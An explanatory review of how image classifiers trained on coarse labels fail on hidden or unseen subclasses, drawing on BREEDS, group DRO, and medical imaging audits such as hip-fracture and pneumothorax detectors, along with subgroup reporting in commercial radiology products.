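# Hidden stratification and subpopulation shift: how classifiers trained on coarse labels handle the subclasses inside them

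## Coarse labels, the subclasses inside them, and how the mix can change

An image classifier is a computer program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Engineers train it on photographs that people have already labelled, adjusting the program until its answers mostly match those labels. Suppose that every dog in the training photographs is a poodle or a terrier. The program may learn to recognise both almost without error, but the training photographs don't determine how it will label a Dalmatian. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) used this example in *BREEDS* to introduce a family of tests in which the training and test photographs show different kinds of the same thing.

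The coarse label ("dog") is a superclass, and the kinds inside it (poodle, terrier, Dalmatian) are subclasses, whether or not anybody has labelled them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) pointed out that medical labels are nearly always coarse. For example, "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. They call it hidden stratification when a superclass contains unlabelled subclasses on which a program performs differently, so that the average conceals the difference. Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of subclasses between training and use. In the extreme case, a subclass such as the Dalmatian is absent from training. The two problems often occur together, because a weakness on a small subclass barely affects the average until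 that subclass becomes more common.

### From a picture to a label

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which have two parts that matter here. The larger part computes a long list of numbers, called features, from the picture. For each label, the last layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, write the network as L ∘ f, where f computes the features and L turns them into scores. L receives only the features, so if f computes identical features for a Dalmatian and a cow, no choice of L can separate them.

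Training needs a measure of error. The usual one is a loss, a number that grows as the score for the correct label falls relative to the others. For n training pictures x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, the standard procedure looks for the network f that makes the average loss as small as possible:

R(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimization, "empirical" because the average is over the training examples rather than all the data the program might later process. Each picture has weight 1/n, so a subclass's influence on the result depends on how many pictures it has and how badly the network currently does on them, regardless of how important the subclass is to anyone.

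### Average accuracy and worst-subclass accuracy

In Sohoni and colleagues' formal setup, each input x has a superclass y and a subclass z, and every subclass belongs to exactly one superclass. The subclass therefore determines the superclass, but not the reverse. For example, every Dalmatian is a dog, but not every dog is a Dalmatian. The training data include x and y but not z.

Write p(c) for the share of subclass c in the population, and a(c) for the accuracy on it, meaning the fraction of its members that get the right *superclass*. (Nobody asks the program to name the breed.) Then

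overall accuracy = Σ p(c) · a(c)

worst-subclass accuracy = the smallest a(c)

The same sum gives the accuracy on a single superclass, if p(c) is the share within that superclass. An invented example with 1,000 photographs of dogs shows how far the two measures can part:

| Subclass | Photographs | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 600 | 99% | 594 |
| Terrier | 360 | 97.5% | 351 |
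| Dalmatian | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| All dogs | 1,000 | 96.5% | 965 |

With only the labels "dog" and "cat", the program's 50% accuracy on Dalmatians is no better than a coin toss, yet its superclass accuracy is 96.5%. If it got every Dalmatian wrong, that figure would still be 94.5%. In a town with 400 Dalmatians, 400 poodles and 200 terriers per 1,000 dogs, the same program would get 200 + 396 + 195 = 791 right. Its accuracy would drop to 79.1% only because the subclass proportions p(c) are different.

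Real gaps can be wider than this. Sohoni and colleagues trained a network to classify celebrity faces in the CelebA dataset as blond or not blond. Overall accuracy was 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst subclass, blond men, was 40.3%. Only 6% of the blond faces were male. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. The paper's standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The smallest group, water birds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

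Worst-subclass accuracy is only as informative as the list of subclasses used to compute it. Grouping all the images a classifier gets wrong would produce a "subclass" with zero accuracy, but that result would be uninformative. Sohoni and colleagues therefore assume that subclasses are meaningful kinds with some structure of their own. Someone must still judge which subclasses meet that standard, and the judgment may need revising. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that new treatments and previously unseen diseases can make a set of medical subclasses obsolete at any time. Subclasses also have subclasses of their own. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, most existing methods lost much of their worst-group accuracy, even though the group labels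 stayed the same.

### Unlabelled, rare and absent subclasses

A classifier can do poorly on a subclass because it is unlabelled, rare in the training data, or missing from the data entirely. These problems need different remedies, and a method that works for one may be useless for another.

A training set may contain many examples of a subclass without labelling it, as when Dalmatians are all labelled "dog". This often does no harm, but it causes problems when the subclass is harder than its neighbours or lacks a convenient cue that they have. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, for example, found a network missing collapsed lungs when no chest drain was in the picture. The immediate difficulty is measuring the problem, since nobody can compute a(c) without knowing which pictures belong to c. People can label the subclasses in the test set by hand, which is far less work than relabelling the training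 data.

Sohoni and colleagues also give a reason to hope that the features reveal the subclass. The network's answer is a fixed function of the features, so if two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the network would have to be equally accurate on both. If it is less accurate on one, more of that subclass must lie across the boundary between the labels, so the two are separable to some degree. The larger the gap in accuracy, the more separable they are. In principle, this makes the worst failures the easiest to find, though subclasses that are separable to some degree may not form clean clusters that developers can identify. Developers can't count on metadata to identify them either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the available metadata, while methods for protecting subgroups tend to assume that the groups are known or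 can be approximated.

Rarity causes a different problem, which can persist even when every subclass label is known. Sohoni and colleagues constructed an example in which each input is a pair of numbers. The positive superclass has a large subclass packed tightly around (4, 4) and a rare one around (−4, 2). The negative superclass is its mirror image, with a large subclass around (−4, −4) and a rare one around (4, −2). The classifier is a straight line, with a cap on the size of its weights. As the rare subclasses shrink, the line with the lowest average loss comes to depend only on the large ones, and it labels an input positive when the two numbers add up to more than zero. This classifies (4, 4) correctly, but (−4, 2) adds up to −2, and nearly all of that rare subclass is misclassified.

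Yet there is a line that gets everything right. Its score is four times the second number minus the first, which equals 12 for both (4, 4) and (−4, 2). Training by average loss does not produce this line because it is slightly worse for the majority. As the share α of the rare subclasses goes to zero, worst-subclass accuracy also goes to zero under average-loss training, but approaches 100% under training for the worst subclass.

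In principle, the remedy for rarity is to replace the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest, which is what group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes. The groups must be known, so a subclass that is both rare and unlabelled has to be found before the method can protect it. Some subclasses are also what Sohoni and colleagues call inherently hard. They resemble another superclass so closely that no classifier of the given type does well on them, and reweighting doesn't help. Another limit is that large networks can often fit every training picture, including the rare ones. The loss is then close to zero for every group, so focusing on the group with the highest loss has almost no effect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly and both scored 41.1% on the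 worst group at test time. Group DRO did better only after they constrained the network, for instance by stopping training early.

Reweighting cannot help with a subclass that is absent from the training data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data as a mixture of groups with shares α and the data met in use as a mixture of the same groups with shares β. A larger weight can make up for a rare group's small α, but an absent group has α = 0 and β above zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. The guarantee behind group DRO also covers only groups in the training data. Loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst part, and a network that does well on its worst training group does well on every mixture of those groups. None of these mixtures includes Dalmatians. If the test pictures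 come from the same source as the training pictures, an ordinary test set has no Dalmatians either, so p(c) is zero and the test average does not measure how well the network handles them.

The remaining options are to collect some Dalmatians or to obtain features that happen to carry over to them, either by training on more varied dogs or by starting from a network already trained on a much larger collection of images (pretraining). Results so far have been poor. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained networks. The methods brought consistent gains where the main problem was a misleading cue or an imbalance between the labels, but none where groups were absent from training.

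In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested five network designs on subclasses left out of training. Superclass accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on most of their benchmarks, and by 7 to 13 on a wildlife photograph benchmark whose training set covered thousands of species. The networks' confidence, the probability they assign to their own answer, fell by only 2 to 16 points. Spreading the same number of training pictures over more subclasses reduced this overconfidence without removing it. In the one check they ran on pretraining, it also reduced overconfidence without removing it, but accuracy fell by about as much as before. Yang and colleagues, however, found higher worst-group accuracy with larger and more diverse pretraining datasets, so the value of pretraining remains unsettled.

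### A new subclass is not a new class

When a Dalmatian appears, one of the classifier's existing labels is correct. This separates the problem from open-set recognition, the task of noticing inputs to which no known label applies. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates that task with a self-driving car trained to recognise cars by day. The system should flag a bicycle as unknown because it is a new category, but ideally it should still recognise a car at night, which is a familiar category under unfamiliar conditions. The bicycle is usually called a semantic shift and the car at night a covariate shift. *SmoothOperator* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the set of labels changes or the labels keep their meaning while the inputs change.

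Su and colleagues remark that an unseen subclass fits neither description cleanly. The label stays valid, as it does for the car at night, but the kind of thing in the picture has changed rather than the lighting. A classifier should decline to label a bicycle, but declining to label a Dalmatian is a failure, though perhaps a tolerable one. Tools made to detect images like the bicycle are also weak at detecting images like the Dalmatian. Su and colleagues set a standard confidence-based alarm to go off on 5% of pictures from familiar subclasses. It caught only 12 to 16% of pictures from unseen subclasses on their three larger-gap benchmarks, and 6% on the wildlife photographs.

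Whether something is a new class or a new subclass depends on the list of labels. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. The digits 0 and 2 belong to the same class when a program sorts digits into even and odd, but to different classes when it identifies each digit. Similarly, a Dalmatian is a new subclass for a program that separates dogs from cats, but a new class for one that identifies breeds. People also revise these lists, and when they split a label, everything attached to the old label has to be reassigned to the new ones.

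People value, permit and forbid things under coarse descriptions, often before anyone has distinguished the kinds of thing those descriptions cover. Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering, in which concepts that worked in one picture of the world break down in a finer one. A filter that blocks "harmful" text is a modest practical example. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) scored such filters on seven categories of harm, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 0.556, with scores for individual categories ranging from 0.384 to 0.775. Large and small models did poorly on the same categories, which the paper attributes more to how the categories are defined than to the capacity of the models. If that is right, part of the problem lies in what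 people meant by the label. The question behind the study of coarse labels is then whether a value, permission or prohibition extends to every subclass later found in its object, applies only to the subclasses that were familiar when it was learned, or leaves a choice that nobody has yet made.

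## Medical imaging: good averages that conceal failing subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for hidden stratification in three X-ray collections, one each of hips, limbs and chests. For the 2020 conference version, they added a controlled experiment on everyday photographs. Each X-ray network did well on average but clearly worse on at least one subclass. In the chest X-rays, the subclass with worse results contained the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

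Most of the results are given as sensitivity or as the area under the curve (AUC). Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the program flags, so a sensitivity of 0.98 means that it misses two in every hundred of them. It depends on the threshold, the score above which the program flags an image. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

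### Three ways to find a weak subclass

In schema completion, people decide in advance which subclasses matter and label them in the test set. A professional body could agree on the list of labels, called the schema, and every developer would then report on the same subclasses. But a subclass nobody thought of stays unmeasured, and labelling every conceivable one is slow or impossible. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, mention a skin-lesion dataset with over 2,000 diagnostic categories that still left out important visual variants.

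In error auditing, a specialist looks through the program's mistakes for a common feature, then labels that feature and measures its effect. This takes less work and can reveal unexpected subclasses, but the specialist has to notice the pattern. A rare subclass may contribute too few errors to form one, even if the program gets nearly all of its members wrong. Audits can still catch problems that ordinary validation misses. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* describes a hip-fracture model that had performed exceptionally well on images from outside its home hospital. The audit found troublesome errors on patients with atypical anatomy, which the researchers considered a barrier to safe use.

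In algorithmic measurement, software searches for failing subclasses, typically by grouping similar images and checking whether any group has an unusually high error rate. This saves specialists' time, though someone must still look at a suspicious group and work out what its images share. The method can find only subclasses that the network's features separate.

### Rarity and wrong labels under controlled conditions

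Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four causes of poor performance on a subclass: few examples, unreliable labels, subtle visual features, and a spurious correlate, which is something that accompanies the label in the training data but isn't part of its meaning. Hospital data tend to mix these causes. To study the first two separately, the researchers used CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 20 superclasses, each with five equally common subclasses.

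In one experiment, a network was trained on the superclass labels alone and its superclass accuracy was measured on each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on its superclass as a whole. All the subclasses were equally common, so rarity cannot explain these gaps.

Accuracy will differ somewhat by chance between any five groups within a superclass. The researchers therefore shuffled the subclass labels within each superclass and measured again. The variance in accuracy between groups fell by 66% on average. Because variance is a squared measure, accuracy differed roughly 1.7 times as much between real subclasses as between random groups of the same size.

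Next they damaged the training data for two randomly chosen subclasses, dolphins and mountains. In one version they removed 75% of the subclass's images, and in another they gave 25% of the subclass's images a random wrong superclass label. The table gives superclass accuracy in each case.

| Training data | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | All outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
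| 75% of subclass removed | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| 25% of subclass mislabelled | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

Removing dolphin images lowered performance on dolphins by 14 points, but on the superclass by only 4. Dolphins are a fifth of the marine mammals, so a 14-point loss on them lowers the superclass figure by just 2.8 points. Two subclasses are too few to establish how large such effects usually are, and mislabelling hurt mountains far more than dolphins for no obvious reason. But the experiment shows that either removing or mislabelling a subclass's images is enough to cause a gap.

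### Rare and subtle hip fractures

The hip network came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and had an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the data by location and visibility. Overall sensitivity was 0.981, but it was only 0.911 on cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 0.900 on subtle ones.

The location labels cover 598 of the 643 fractures, enough to rebuild the overall figure:

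| Location | Fractures | Sensitivity | Detected (fractures × sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcapital | 169 | 0.987 | 166.8 |
| Cervical | 81 | 0.911 | 73.8 |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 0.997 | 318.0 |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 0.957 | 27.8 |
| All four | 598 | 0.981 | 586.4 |

The network missed about 12 of these fractures, and about 7 of the 12 were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 14% of the total. Its sensitivity was 0.911 on cervical fractures and 0.991 on the other three locations together. At a hospital where half the fractures were cervical and the rest occurred in the same proportions as before, its overall sensitivity would be (0.911 + 0.991) / 2, or about 0.951. It would miss about five fractures in a hundred instead of two.

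Cervical fractures were fairly rare in the data, but subtrochanteric fractures were rarer still and the network found a larger share of them. Some cervical fractures may also have been subtle. The published figures list location and visibility separately, so we can't tell from them which mattered more. The choice of threshold was also part of the problem. The subclasses did not differ significantly in AUC, but they did in sensitivity at the network's working threshold. With a threshold low enough to flag half of the hips without fractures, the network caught every cervical fracture and 95% of the subtle ones. Few hospitals would accept that many false alarms, but the result suggests that the network had detected some sign of most of the fractures it missed at its working threshold.

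### Labels that leave out a disease

MURA is a public collection of limb X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal during routine work. The abnormal class includes fractures, metal implants, bone tumours and degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

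Rarity doesn't explain this order, because the network did worse on degenerative disease, which appeared in 43% of the abnormal cases, than on hardware, which appeared in 11%. Degenerative disease stood out for its subtle signs and poor labels. A radiologist's later review of the images showed that the original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 85% of the hardware cases and 92% of the fractures. If the training labels had the same gap, the network learned from examples in which four out of ten degenerative cases were labeled normal. Label quality can't be the whole explanation, because hardware had worse labels than fractures and the network still detected it far better. Metal is much denser than anything else in an X-ray, so it is easy to see.

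The missing labels were probably not random. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter for the patient, and degenerative disease is seldom significant or unexpected. They therefore think this failure is unlikely to be clinically relevant. If so, the network's poor score partly reflects a disagreement about what "abnormal" means. The radiologists may have used the word for findings worth reporting, while any visible disease counted in the later review.

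### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung, making the lung collapse. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a publicly available reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray network. The reproduction was trained on CXR-14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions.

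Error auditing revealed this failure when a radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces were in patients without a drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains and found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. At a threshold that flagged half of the images without a pneumothorax, it missed 1% of the cases with drains and 15% of those without.

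Cases without drains matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, and a drain means that a doctor has already found and treated it. A program meant to alert doctors to new cases is useful only for patients without a drain, and for them its AUC is 0.77. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) point out in *Machine learning for medical imaging* that the drain would not be there before the diagnosis. Deploying the program would therefore raise the share of cases without drains from 20% to nearly all. A test set from the same hospital records would not reveal this shift, since most of its cases have been treated too. Varoquaux and Cheplygina add that the marks dermatologists draw beside skin lesions can mislead a network in a similar way.

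Part of the explanation is probably that the network had learned to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs, but the subclasses differ in other ways too. The training data contained more cases with drains, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected those cases to have better labels. Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists commonly miss them. Nobody compared the same X-rays with and without the drain, so it is unclear how much the network relied on the drain and how much it was unable to detect small pneumothoraces.

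### Looking for the same subclasses by clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether software could find these subclasses without a radiologist. They used k-means clustering, which divides images into a chosen number of groups so that each image's features are as close as possible to the average of its group. They tried two to five groups per superclass, then picked one group with a high error rate and one with a low error rate.

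This worked for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 84% of the low-error images and 17% of the high-error images, a difference that a radiologist comparing the two groups would probably notice. It partly worked on CIFAR-100, where bears made up 36% of the high-error group of carnivores and 6% of the low-error group. It failed on the limb X-rays, where hardware accounted for 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, and degenerative disease for 12% and 8%.

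The network's AUC on those two subclasses differed by 0.22, so their features must differ too, as Sohoni and colleagues argued, but they apparently don't form the compact groups that k-means detects. Later work has gone further with clustering, including Sohoni and colleagues' method GEORGE and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026). The latter studied heart enlargement on chest X-rays and found larger gaps between discovered groups than between groups defined by patient records.

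### A pneumothorax detector that held up

The most direct counter-evidence also concerns pneumothorax. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains. The test set held 2,557 examinations from Australia and the United States. Three specialist chest radiologists decided which ones showed a pneumothorax and distinguished simple cases from tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side.

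| Group | AUC, simple pneumothorax | AUC, tension pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| No air under the skin | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Patient not upright | 0.968 | 0.995 |

Seah and colleagues had defined a fall of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and no group's fall came near that. They attribute the result to the detailed labels. They think networks come to rely on drains partly because most pneumothorax datasets don't label the drain as a separate finding. The largest fall was among patients who were lying down or half sitting, the only one of the four groups not covered by the 124 training labels. They call this circumstantial evidence, and it's weak, since a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is not upright.

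The study had no comparison network trained on the same images without the additional labels. The result could therefore be due to the quality of the data, or to the network detecting pneumothoraces so well that shortcuts would have added little, rather than to the additional labels. The test patients came from the same population as the training patients, though none appeared in both sets. The no-drain comparison is also somewhat lenient, because Seah and colleagues removed every examination with a drain before calculating that AUC. This excluded about 180 examinations with a drain but no simple pneumothorax, on which a network that relied on drains would produce false positives.

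Annalise.ai (whose products are now sold under the name Harrison.ai) makes the system and paid for the study. Nine of the eleven authors were the company's employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two, which makes it harder to dismiss the study as marketing.

Even with these reservations, the result shows that a network can detect a pneumothorax when no drain is present. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* also supports this conclusion.

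For that study, the researchers excluded every image with a drain and marked where each pneumothorax was. Both of their systems had AUCs above 0.94. The test sets differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.77 on CXR-14, but they make it unlikely that 0.77 was the highest achievable AUC.

### Products in use

Similar gaps exist in products that hospitals already use. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested software from the South Korean company Lunit for finding cancer in three-dimensional breast X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the software in 2023, and 44 sites in 16 countries use it. On 163,449 screening examinations from one American hospital network, its AUC was 0.91, close to the 0.93 in the FDA's clearance data. Performance did not differ significantly by race,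 ethnicity or age.

At its commercial threshold, the software flagged 754 of 914 invasive cancers (82%) but only 248 of 454 non-invasive ones (55%). The combined rate of 73% (1,002 of 1,368) understates detection of invasive cancers and overstates detection of non-invasive ones. The AUC was also lower, at 0.80, for examinations showing calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. This is partly because the cancer-free examinations in that comparison also had calcifications, which made them harder to distinguish from the cancers. Three-dimensional breast X-rays may also show small calcifications poorly, which could explain some of the drop. Lunit helped fund the study, and three of its employees co-wrote it.

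A breakdown by race, ethnicity and age would have shown no problem with this product. Yet reviews of published evidence usually look for results on those groups, and even these are seldom reported. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, examined 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for any group defined by sex, age or race and ethnicity, and newer studies were not significantly more likely to do so. Among 505 FDA-listed devices with a clinical study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found information on sex subgroups for 28.7% and on age subgroups for 23.2%. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product with results by age, sex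 or ethnicity.

Walston and colleagues also give a formula for how badly a program could be doing on a group whose results are missing. If overall sensitivity is S and the group makes up a share x of the cases, the worst possibility is that every missed case belongs to that group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

When the formula gives a negative number, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero. For the hip network, S is 0.981 and cervical fractures are 12.6% of the 643 cases, so from the overall figure alone, sensitivity on them could be as low as 0.85. For a given overall sensitivity, this minimum is lower for smaller groups. In an example from Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, a detector with 95% sensitivity could miss every case of an aggressive cancer that makes up 5% of the total.

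### What regulators require

US rules already require some subgroup analysis. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) requires test data with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts", such as patients with associated diseases or images acquired in a particular way. For software that moves urgent scans up the queue, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires a summary of results by factors such as lesion characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment. Manufacturers may therefore have done more subgroup testing than the reviews could find. They don't have to publish the evidence they submit, as Walston and colleagues note. But the rules give only general examples of cohorts, so whether a pneumothorax detector must be tested on patients without drains depends on someone recognising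 them as an important cohort.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that professional bodies list the subclasses for each medical task in advance and mark the few that are both dangerous to miss and likely to cause trouble. Developers would have to report results on each of these "subsets of concern", such as subtle fractures or pneumothorax without a chest tube. If a test set had too few examples of a subclass, they would collect more of those instead of thousands more random cases. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon accept that some subclasses will escape any list and want specialists to keep auditing errors after a product goes on sale. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, published in July 2026, adds a local version, in which each hospital keeps its own record of a program's performance by scanner, setting and clinically important subgroup. Such a record would help the imagined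 hospital with many cervical fractures, whose problem a national average would conceal.

According to comments from the American College of Radiology, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to reduce review before sale by exempting certain types of radiology AI from premarket notification, the usual route to clearance. The partial exemption would come with additional controls, but it would cover the triage software whose rule now requires results by disease stage and lesion type.

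## Testing classifiers on subclasses absent from training

Hospital data rarely allow a clean test of how a classifier handles a subclass missing from its training data, because researchers can't easily control which kinds of case the training data include. Such a test is easier with everyday photographs. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection widely used to train and compare image classifiers, has 1,000 labelled classes, many as narrow as "Siamese cat" or "bloodhound". Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS by grouping these classes into superclasses, so they needed no new photographs or labels. Because every picture comes from the same collection, a fall in accuracy on unseen subclasses is unlikely to reflect a change in how people took or labelled the pictures.

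Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built a smaller test of this kind by hand in 2019, but Santurkar and colleagues note that the ImageNet classes it used are no longer publicly available.

### How BREEDS is built

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so a hierarchy of superclasses already exists, but it is poorly suited to grouping images. Some of its groups are abstract, such as "covering", which includes both umbrellas and roofs although they look nothing alike. The level of detail is uneven, and the part of the hierarchy under "dog" is 25 times as large as the part under "cat". A class can also have several parents. Other researchers had grouped the ImageNet classes by clustering WordNet automatically, and two of their superclasses, "covering" and "commodity", shared 49 classes, so an image from any of those classes would have had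 two correct answers.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore repaired the hierarchy by hand. They wanted the members of each group to share visual characteristics rather than a function, and groups at the same depth to be equally specific. They deleted abstract groups such as "covering", merged redundant levels, added placeholder levels to move some groups deeper, and assigned new parents to classes left without one. These changes put "dog" at the same depth as "cat" and "flower". They dropped the few ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere.

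Software does the rest. The user chooses a depth, and each group at that depth becomes a superclass. The program discards superclasses with too few subclasses, draws an equal number of subclasses at random from each of the others, and splits them at random into two halves. The network trains on one half, the source subclasses, and the researchers then test it on the other half, the target subclasses. The list of superclass labels stays the same throughout. They made four tasks this way:

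| Task | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3 | 13 | 20 | mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 5 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 5 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

In Living-17, for instance, a network is trained on bloodhounds and Pekinese for the class "dog" and tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. For "bear", it is trained on sloth bears and American black bears and tested on polar bears and brown bears. For "ape", it is trained on gibbons and orangutans and tested on gorillas and chimpanzees.

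### How far accuracy falls

Santurkar and colleagues trained six network designs by the standard method of minimizing average loss. In most cases, accuracy was more than 30% lower on the target subclasses than on the source subclasses. The table gives their figures for ResNet-50, a common design. Relative accuracy is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. The last column shows target accuracy after they retrained only the last layer on labelled pictures of the target subclasses.

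| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Relative accuracy | Target accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 68% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 57% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 63% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 47% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would score between 3% and 8% on these tasks, so a good deal of what the network learned from bloodhounds carries over to papillons. The losses are still large, and in 2026 Su and colleagues reported drops of about the same size for unseen subclasses, 29 to 40 points. Narrow superclasses should make the shift milder because their subclasses are more closely related, but the four tasks are hard to rank because they also differ in the number of labels and the number of training pictures per label.

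Averages over superclasses hide variation here too. Accuracy on source subclasses was fairly even across superclasses, but the drop in accuracy on target subclasses varied widely. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that networks may be more sensitive to a change of subclass in some categories, but their data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

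Networks that did better on the source subclasses also tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy on the target subclasses. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that ordinary progress in image recognition also helps with new subclasses. But six designs are a small sample, and the differences among the more accurate ones are slight. On Entity-30, ResNet-18 kept 57% of its accuracy and the larger ResNet-34 kept 58%. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data along a nearly straight line, and found that the relationship is nonlinear when the mix of subpopulations changes. Extending the BREEDS trend to much better networks would therefore be risky.

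Retraining the last layer recovered between 58% and 81% of the loss in the table. The features computed from a papillon thus contain much of what a network needs to classify it as a dog, which bears on whether networks fail on new subclasses because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it. Networks trained from scratch on the target subclasses did better still. The recovery figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried 13 learning rates for the new layer and kept the one with the best test accuracy. Retraining also requires labelled pictures of the target subclasses, which a developer doesn't have for a subclass they didn't foresee.

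### Training methods that were meant to help

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether several training methods that make networks less sensitive to pixel changes also help with new subclasses. Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny alterations chosen to fool the network. Erase noise blanks out a random block of each picture, and Gaussian noise adds random speckle. Stylized training repaints the pictures so that texture becomes a poor guide and the network has to rely more on shape.

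Adversarial training and erase noise raised relative accuracy by a few percentage points at most. For ResNet-50 on Entity-13, mild adversarial training raised target accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0% and lowered source accuracy from 91.5% to 89.9%, so relative accuracy rose from 68% to 70%. On Living-17, the same training lowered target accuracy from 58.2% to 56.0%. Erase noise raised ResNet-18's target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 59.6%. The margins of error on these target accuracies are about 1 to 2.5 points either way, so several of the differences could be due to chance.

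Stylized training did clearly worse, cutting ResNet-18's target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 44.0%. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important cue for recognising new subclasses. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The network's source accuracy also fell, from 92.0% to 79.2%, and networks with lower source accuracy tended to have lower relative accuracy anyway. Training with Gaussian noise, which doesn't single out texture in the same way, also lowered accuracy considerably.

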